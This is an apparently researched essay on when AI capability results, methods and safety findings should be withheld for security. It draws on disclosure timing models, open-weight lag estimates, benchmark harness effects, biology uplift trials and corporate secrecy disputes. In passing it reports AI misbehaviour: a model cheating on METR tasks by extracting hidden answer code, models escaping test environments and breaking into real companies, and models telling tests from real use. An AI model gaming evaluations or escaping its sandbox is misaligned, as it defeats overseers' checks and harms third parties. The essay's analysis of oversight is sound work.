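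This makes the time between a visible fix and a completed update more dangerous, but it is not a reason to keep a flaw from the developer, who cannot fix it without knowing about it. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. That precaution protects them less if an attacker can use a model to work out the flaw from the fix, so sending updates out faster would help more than keeping the reports private.

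### A race between two dates

The answer depends largely on timing. Harm is possible from the month an adversary can use a result until the month defenders are ready for it. If defenders are ready first, there is no such period.

In an example with invented numbers, an adversary needs one month to use a published result and would otherwise reach it alone in month 4. Defenders need five months to prepare once they learn of the result. If nobody tells them, they learn of it when the adversary first uses it.

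| What the reviewer does (invented numbers) | Adversary can use the result | Defenders are ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | Month 1 | Month 5 | 4 months |
| Stays silent until the adversary acts | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 months |
| Tells defenders privately now and publishes in month 4 or later | Month 4 | Month 5 | 1 month |

Silence is the worst choice here. It holds the adversary back by three months but holds defenders back by four.

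Now suppose that the adversary would need 24 months on his own, and that defenders would discover the result in month 12. If the reviewer withholds the result, defenders are ready in month 17, seven months before the adversary, so they are never exposed. Publishing immediately would still leave them exposed for four months.

With these numbers, withholding a result is better than publishing it immediately only if defenders would discover it more than a month before the adversary, who needs a month to make use of a publication. A reviewer who wants to withhold one should therefore have some reason to think that defenders will discover it first.

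If a company applied a six-month embargo like DeepMind's to the 24-month example and warned nobody, the four months of exposure would still happen, but six months later.

Telling defenders privately looks best in both examples, but the model assumes that the warning reaches every defender and never leaks. A small manufacturer that is not on the list learns of the result only when the reviewer publishes in month 4. It is ready in month 9, so it is exposed for five months, one more than if the reviewer had published at once. A longer list would protect more companies but make a leak more likely. Fouchier raised the same problem about the flu papers.

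The model also assumes that defenders eventually succeed. If no defence exists, as with some viruses, exposure never ends once it begins, and publishing now only makes it begin three months sooner. Withholding the result is then better, at least for security.

It also treats every month of exposure as equally bad. One intelligence service that uses a flaw sparingly may do less damage in a year than a thousand criminals do in a week, and publication is more likely to attract the criminals. Finally, the reviewer has to guess all these dates. If an adversary already has the result and is using it unnoticed, withholding it could leave defenders exposed for years.

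### How long before an adversary gets there alone?

It is probably hardest to guess when the adversary would gain the capability without the published result. For an AI capability, the best available evidence is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, because anyone can then download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months since January. It compared them on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This definition is generous because an open model can count as caught up while its estimated score is still slightly lower. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises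 the average to six months.

Even six months may be too short an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies that build closed models also keep some of their best ones unreleased, and Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public scores.

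In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar lag in hacking, of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models that had come out four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

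The lag also depends on the task. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 then overtook it but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea of how much time a restriction can gain. Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April. Just over four months later, on 14 August, GLM-5.3's Chinese developer Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kumari reports that when Anthropic later tested both models on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced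 complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

On that test, an open model nearly caught up in about five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but Epoch AI reached a broadly similar figure in October, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Restricting Mythos Preview seems to have given defenders only months of extra time.

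AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use that time only if they know what is coming, so this is a reason to publish a capability result soon after a closed model achieves it. Z.ai used its two-week delay to test its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. Two weeks may be long enough for a browser developer to write a patch, but it is hardly enough for a hospital to replace an old server.

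### From capabilities to methods

A four-month lag in capability does not mean that a method would stay secret for four months. Another developer can reach the same score without discovering the method, for example by using more data or training its model on a better model's answers. Or it may already know the method but lack the chips to use it. The measured lags also come from a period when companies published some of their methods and other methods may have leaked, so they can't show how long open models would have taken to catch up if every method had stayed secret.

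The most detailed guide for methods is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They consulted 20 experts on how AI developers could protect techniques for building and running models, but took no position on which techniques should be secret.

A method is easiest to keep secret if it is complicated, few people need it for their work, and it leaves no trace that outsiders can see. Someone can easily give away a two-sentence tuning trick in a conversation, but it is hard to steal a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code that way. Some training tricks are invisible in the finished model, but outsiders easily noticed and copied the idea of a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. Benchmark scores can reveal part of a model's design,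 so publishing a capability result may give away a little about the method.

A company's most valuable methods are not always the hardest to steal. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is short enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain a method. The experts worried most about employees who say too much at a party or a conference, former staff, and staff whom a foreign government has bribed. They thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords. Conjecture's advice to pass on secrets by word of mouth avoids a paper trail, but it doesn't stop employees from talking.

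The main remedy is to divide the company into compartments, so that a thief who gets into one learns little about the others. In one of the report's scenarios, a data researcher needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. With basic security, she can open the full recipe. With stricter rules, a colleague writes her a summary that leaves the recipe out. At the highest level, she works in a separate shielded building and does not know who works on the recipe, so her request goes through an administrator. Such rules would slow a company's own research, so few companies would accept them unless they expected a determined attack by a powerful state.

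A secret stops being valuable when someone else discovers it or newer techniques make it obsolete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they don't estimate how many fall into each group. They cite a finding that between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret that halves a company's computing needs is worth about eight months of the field's ordinary progress.

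*Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* (Léveillé, 2019) argued earlier that secrecy achieves even less. It urged the Pentagon to publish most of its AI algorithms because the best teams in AI contests tend to finish close together. In a 2017 image-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries scored above 95%. Léveillé argued that a rival such as China would therefore gain little from American algorithms that it could not get from public research, and that the Pentagon should instead hide what it intends to use the algorithms for.

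But entrants in such contests often shared their code, which may be why they finished so close together. The best AI companies now publish much less and have kept a lead of several months. Léveillé was right that the lead would be short, but a few months can matter a great deal to defenders who use them to prepare.

The value of a stolen method also depends on who steals it. A criminal can do little with a large-scale training method except sell it to someone with chips, data and engineers, so such methods are mainly a concern when the adversary is a state. But techniques for improving a finished model are often cheap and work on models that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these techniques may deserve particular attention, since a small team or even one person could use them to make one of those models more dangerous.

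## Why is the test hard to apply to learned systems?

A wartime censor who read that a troopship would leave New York on Tuesday knew what the sentence meant and how a submarine commander would use it. Somebody had set the date, so it was either right or wrong, and it was of little use to the enemy once the ship had arrived. The 1943 Code could therefore list ship movements as a restricted subject, and a station manager with no naval training could follow that rule.

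Suppose a reviewer reads that a new model can complete half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. The model learned this ability in training; nobody programmed it in. The figure depends on how the model was tested, a customer may get a different result, and the same skill could help repair a hospital's software or break into it. The reviewer has to guess about all of this before she can say whether the figure would help an adversary.

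### Nobody has a full list of what a model can do

Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, so they may miss abilities they don't test for. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report's statement that new capabilities are often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

The tests are also becoming less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, even with full access to them, their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

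A model can also change while its name stays the same. AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved between April and May, and ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* notes that this happened without a new model release. If a reviewer had cleared a statement about "Mythos Preview" in April, readers in May might have applied it to a system that was noticeably better at hacking.

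However, a reviewer deciding whether to publish a capability result only needs to know what the document reveals, not everything the model can do. A table of chess scores, for example, mostly reveals how well the model plays chess. The developer's incomplete knowledge of the model matters much more when the company is deciding whether to release the weights, because anyone who downloads them gets every ability the model has, including those nobody has found yet.

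### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves, and the score depends on how efficiently the player does this compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it.

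ARC Prize publishes both figures because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

OpenAI had run into this problem before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the benchmark's puzzles. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once a game's record passed 175,000 characters. When they changed the two settings responsible, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

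People often leave out such conditions when they repeat a score. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses and Astra's comparable score was 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made this comparison without mentioning the different harnesses.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had a different problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimates in METR (2026) vary enormously with the treatment of such attempts:

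| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

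Which figure is more useful to an adversary depends on what he wants to do. If he planned to use Astra, he would set it up as well as he could, and OpenAI recommends the necessary settings to all its developer customers, so 99.9% is closer to what he would get. If he were choosing between companies, he might learn more from the 62.7%. But both scores are for puzzle games, so he could not learn much from either about whether Astra would help him attack anything.

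A hacker might be most interested in the figure for Sol that counts cheating as success, because getting at files that somebody meant to hide is close to what he wants from a model. That is also the figure METR's tasks are least able to measure. An adversary who wanted ordinary software for a weapon would care more about the 11.3-hour figure, because a program that only appears to pass its tests would be useless to him.

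Given this uncertainty, a reviewer could prudently assume that the adversary will achieve the highest plausible score, but that would make almost any result look more dangerous. It would also overlook how little an adversary can plan around a figure that might be 11 hours or 270. A better set-up, which is a kind of method, raised the ARC-AGI-3 scores. If the test had measured something dangerous, a description of that set-up would have helped an adversary with access to the model more than the score would.

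### Selling the model gives away the finding

When a company withholds a report about a model but sells the model, any customer can still test it. Similarly, if a wartime shipping line had kept a sailing date out of the newspapers but printed it on tickets that anyone could buy, it would have hidden the date only from people who didn't buy one.

Safeguards make it harder to get dangerous information from a model, though perhaps not by much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) let people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments use several leading models. By their own account, 89.6% of the participants had little difficulty getting information with both harmful and harmless uses. The researchers had given them legitimate tasks, so a criminal might have more trouble.

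An adversary may also be able to test a similar model from another company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics considered GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If they were right, someone without access to Mythos Preview could have learned roughly what it could do by testing GPT-5.5. Once an open-weight model catches up, which usually takes months, an adversary can test it on their own computers without any company noticing.

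But people with access to a model don't always discover what it can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best work. A published result might help such people, especially if it explains how the testers prompted the model. Some tests are also expensive to repeat. To reproduce ARC Prize's Astra scores, an outsider would need thousands of dollars and a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish in full.

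Withholding a report on a model that is already on sale might hinder a careless or impatient adversary, but it would do little to stop a determined one. He only needs to know whether the model helps with his own plan, and he can find that out by trying it, without reproducing a careful measurement.

Withholding results makes more sense when the model has not been released outside the company. In an article, METR argues that the public deserves to know how developers manage the risks of unreleased models, but concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some security. It compares dangerous capabilities to unpatched software flaws, which a responsible researcher would not announce on the day of discovery. Until the model is released, an adversary would have to steal it or get the information from an insider to learn what is in the report.

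### The same skill serves attack and defence

The wartime Code sorted information by subject, which worked reasonably well for ship movements because few listeners had much need to know them. Sorting by subject works badly for programming and biology, where the same finding can matter to both attackers and defenders.

A model that gets better at finding flaws in a web browser can help the browser's developer fix them and a criminal exploit them. The Decoder reports that AISI made this point about its results for Mythos Preview, noting that such abilities could significantly strengthen cyber defence. A rule against publishing results about hacking would keep those results from developers as well as criminals.

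Such a rule could also miss research that makes models better at hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, a paper on how to make a model better at ordinary programming may also explain how to make it better at hacking, even if the paper never mentions security.

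The same problem affects scores. In a post about a biology experiment, METR (2026) notes that many benchmark scores appear to be highly correlated across fields. A reader who sees that a model is unusually good at programming can guess that it is good at several other things. To hide the hacking ability completely, a company would also have to hide the programming score, which is one of the main things its customers want to know.

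*Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, a blog post from April 2026, suggests that Anthropic deliberately trained the model for hacking through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This is only a suspicion, and it conflicts with the account that the skill was a by-product of general training. If the skill came from special training, a reviewer can withhold the practice tasks and the reward system without restricting the rest of the company's research. If it was a by-product, there is no separate training method to withhold.

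Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by sorting findings by the step of an attack they help with. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, separate finding a vulnerability from turning it into an attack. Knowing about a vulnerability helps defenders a lot, because they can fix it. A complete attack is more useful to criminals, although developers sometimes need one to see how serious a flaw is.

Biology has similar steps. Growing human cells in a dish is a routine skill in medical research, whereas there are far fewer harmless reasons to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The flu papers show that even findings about how to do the latter can help public health officials. Sorting by step is still more accurate than sorting by subject, but it requires a reviewer who knows the field, whereas the station manager could use his list without knowing anything about submarines.

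### Even a large experiment leaves the benefit uncertain

A reviewer could try to measure how much a model helps an adversary. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help beginners do the sort of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

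The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

From June to August 2025, participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three main tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into larger loops called plasmids, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did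 not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI doing anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They added this analysis after seeing how low the success rates were, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

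The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI also seemed to help people make progress even when they didn't finish. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average.

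The participants may also have underused the models. Four in ten of those with access to AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

A real attacker would face problems that the trial left out, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory, but he might have more time, more experience or better models. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now outdated, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that current models could do. According to METR's post, the study cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company with a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it cannot wait for such an experiment.

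The results also depend heavily on the type of task. Zhang and colleagues published in the same month as Hong and colleagues, but tested people on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

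A reviewer who had read only this study would be much more worried than one who had read only the laboratory trial. The two studies are consistent, because someone can answer a difficult question about a virus without being able to keep a dish of cells alive. Keeping the cells alive takes the practical "know-how" that the National Academies panel described in 1982.

Expert judgment may not help much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the laboratory results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the main tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but were not chosen for their knowledge of viruses, came closest, at 16%. With only 17 virologists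 in the sample, this is weak evidence that they are worse judges than other people, but it suggests that a reviewer should not treat a virologist's confident estimate as a measurement.

These experiments can still narrow the range of reasonable opinion. The laboratory trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models gave beginners a tenfold advantage at typical tasks, and it provides a baseline for later trials. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. METR's post recommends running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the faster tests that companies rely on. A reviewer often needs only a rough idea of the benefit, which regular trials could provide.

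But even a perfect trial of this kind would measure the benefit of using a model, whereas the enemy-benefit test concerns the benefit of reading a publication about it. To measure that, researchers would have to give every participant the same model and only half of them the report. Reviewers of ordinary capability results have no comparable evidence.

Hong and colleagues faced the question with their own paper. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing it and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on the board. The paper could conceivably help an adversary, because the finding that AI didn't help most beginners might persuade him to look for a trained biologist instead. However, he could probably have reached the same conclusion without it.

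### What a reviewer can still judge

The enemy-benefit test works better on things with a specific use. A working exploit is the closest AI equivalent of a sailing date. It attacks a particular program, it either works or doesn't, and it loses much of its value once people install the fix. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks when testers directed it to and gave it network access, and no single fix would reduce the value of that finding in the same way.

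A training recipe is harder to judge, but a reviewer can still ask who could follow it, how much computation it needs and what it makes a model better at. A recipe that needs little computation and teaches an open-weight model to write exploits is an obvious candidate for withholding, though its developer could publish how well the resulting model performed.

A reviewer can also inspect a dataset directly. The answers to a test on fixing failed virus experiments, for example, contain advice that could help someone carry out such experiments, whereas a model's overall score does not. She may not be able to read millions of entries, but she can search them for particular viruses or techniques and have a specialist check a sample. She should also check whether the material is already available. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two of the public tests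 online in full, so withholding those questions from a new dataset would keep nothing from an adversary.

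## What does withholding cost, and how can outsiders check it?

A reviewer gets much less feedback when she is too cautious than when she is too lax. Critics who read a dangerous result she published may tell her it was a mistake, but hardly anyone can tell her that a result she withheld was harmless, because they haven't seen it. Other people bear the losses from her caution.

### Claims that only the company can check

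The most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify, as Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*. His example is a series of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer, in which models escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Holz credits the companies for reporting the incidents, but says outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them.

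InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, gives some details that support him. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies because a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Two of those companies learned of the break-in from Anthropic. A victim might notice an intruder without help but would struggle to work out that the intruder was an AI model taking a test.

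Outsiders can check more when a company gives them access. OpenAI let METR investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so METR could test OpenAI's account of the attack. But OpenAI limited the inquiry, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. An OpenAI vice-president wanted to be sure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, worried that METR would not get enough access.

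Test scores raise the same problem. AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Readers therefore don't know how far to trust a high score. Anthropic published an unusual amount about Mythos Preview, but outsiders still could not repeat the tests behind the main safety claims.

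The index measures openness in general, so it does not show how much companies withhold for security reasons. Tech Policy Press contrasts the companies' hacking disclosures with OpenAI's mathematical proofs, which anyone can check, and calls for public, standardised tests to make the disclosures easier to check.

### Findings that other developers could have used

If a company discovers that a safety method fails and tells nobody, its competitors may waste months repeating the experiment or keep relying on the method. The break-ins are not a clear example of this, because Anthropic seems to have found its cases only by going back through its records and could not have shared them before then. InfoCom reports that Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company after a testing error similar to the one that affected Anthropic, so an early warning from either company could have helped the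 other.

A dispute at OpenAI is better evidence that secrecy can hinder safety work. Many current models write out their reasoning. Researchers read this "chain of thought" to see how a model makes decisions, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, feared that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. To check such an agreement, outsiders would need to know something about each company's designs, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

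OpenAI fired all three in September 2026. It said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and denied that it was punishing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but people who don't know exactly what they may share will probably share less than the rules allow.

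Nobody outside the companies knows how much useful safety research they keep to themselves. Much of it may be unpublished because the results were minor or nobody had time to write them up. Companies can share findings privately with each other, which avoids some duplicated work but doesn't help university researchers.

### Security as an excuse

Around the end of 1943, Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, complained publicly that people without authority were censoring the news. He warned that "a miscellany of volunteer firemen" was creating a psychology of overcensorship. According to Time, he meant military security officers, war-plant press agents, various government agencies and a few chambers of commerce.

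*Time*, not Price, accused government bodies of using military security to hide embarrassing facts. It said there had been hundreds of cases, including one in which the Defense Plant Corporation held up a *Tulsa Tribune* story about coal mining for five months. *Time* had its own interest in looser censorship, but Price's remedy suggests that he also saw a problem with who was making the decisions. Until then, the "appropriate authority" that could release restricted information was often the organisation the story was about. Price announced that his office would also act as an appropriate authority, so editors could get a decision from someone the story would not embarrass.

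AI companies have embarrassing results too. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after becoming frustrated with limits on what he could publish. eWeek reports that he described, in a farewell message, a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) instead links his departure to a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that description and said foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. Cunningham may have objected to both the publishing limits and the shift in resources.

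In 2026 the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chris Lehane, who had joined OpenAI as a lobbyist, had killed or sidelined five research projects. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, lists their subjects as AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the divide between urban and rural users, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasting. Lehane told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". In that remark he explained a preference for some kinds of research but didn't deny stopping others. Saunders criticizes the company but accepts that nobody outside it knows what the studies would have found, and that long-run forecasts about such a new technology may be premature.

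OpenAI does not give a security reason in any of these accounts, and one would have been hard to find, because a hostile state gains very little from knowing how many women use ChatGPT. But the accounts do suggest that a company may prefer to keep awkward findings to itself. If it later withholds a result about hacking and simply cites security, outsiders cannot tell whether that was the real reason.

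### A bad motive can protect a good secret

Computer security researchers are unusually suspicious of secrecy, but they accept that it can work. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) concedes that hiding a system's design may make it harder to attack, because an attacker first has to work out how it functions. The paper objects to relying on secrecy as the main protection. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned how the system worked. Secrecy is therefore more useful while someone repairs a flaw than as a substitute for the repair.

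A bad motive doesn't make a particular decision wrong either. Suppose a company withholds a working exploit only because it is embarrassed that its model wrote one. The exploit would still have helped criminals, so the company did the right thing for a poor reason. A sincere reviewer can also suppress something harmless. The four premises of the case for withholding concern the adversary and the public, not the reviewer's motive.

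Motive matters because outsiders usually have to take the decision on trust. Safeguards can reduce how much trust they need.

### Reasons, reviewers and dates

The simplest safeguard is a written statement of what is missing and why. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions had not affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement covering all four companies.

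Readers of such a statement know roughly what was withheld and that someone who has seen it thinks it unimportant. They can't check that judgment, and the person giving the reasons may need the company's permission to publish them. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. That does not mean OpenAI changed the findings, but a communications team has concerns besides security. Written reasons are also easier to judge against published rules, so keeping the White House's testing framework secret makes outside checking harder.

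A reviewer without a stake in the result can test those reasons, but the companies are hiring many of the people who could do this. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes a run of economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies. Professors in philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, depending on the subject, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. A few people move the other way. Brundage's *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* gives independence as one of his reasons, and Cunningham now works at METR.

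Independent reviewers also depend on companies and governments for access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and internal systems, but told employees not to share model architectures, which it thought too likely to leak. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, assessed its safety systems, and METR said that the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving AISI early access to models for safety testing, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

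An expiry date means someone must review the restriction again, at a time when the adversary may have caught up or defenders may have a fix. Without one, a restriction can stay in place after its purpose has gone, as the patent secrecy order on the F-111's radar-absorbing tiles did for more than four years. A date is less useful when the danger does not fade, as with instructions for making a virus. It also achieves little if the reviewer can renew the restriction without thinking, so each renewal should require a new reason, preferably from a different person.

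An appeal can correct an overcautious reviewer. *Time* says that Price and his assistants sometimes overruled security officers who applied the codes "too selfishly". But people can appeal only decisions they know about. Unlike a DeepMind researcher whose paper management has blocked, a hospital that could have used a withheld warning does not know that the warning exists.

Private notice would reach that hospital if it were on the list. Publishing after a delay, as security researchers generally do with software flaws, informs everyone else affected. A company that warns a few defenders and never publishes may prevent some immediate harm, but outsiders can't judge whether it warned the right people in time.

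### A journal that few people can read

Specialists with security clearances can check for mistakes in research that is too sensitive for ordinary reviewers. In 2013 the American intelligence agencies created the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, a classified, peer-reviewed journal. Officials said that researchers doing non-public cybersecurity work had previously lacked a widely recognised, high-quality and secure place to publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*.

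Outsiders know almost nothing about what the journal contains. In response to a Freedom of Information Act request, the NSA released the tables of contents of the first three volumes with many titles removed. Peer review may well have improved the research, but it didn't stop the agency from withholding a title that had already appeared in a public report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

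Cleared reviewers tend to come from the same agencies as the authors, or to depend on those agencies for their clearance. They are well placed to notice a faulty experiment, but their ties to the agency make it harder for them to say that it should publish a result.

### Making the claim fit the evidence

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a system for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that would use outside reviewers and limit what a company could claim without them. It covers published claims that a powerful model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

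Authors would list every such claim in their paper. For each one, they would state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards and other components, and how uncertain the result was. They would then place the claim in one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase the risk of harm | Test questions, code, scoring rules and instructions for repeating the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
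| Controlled | Public release is risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence, to a confidential panel; a summary and reasons for redactions, to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, the reasons for restricting the evidence, and why neither other tier would work | Background only |

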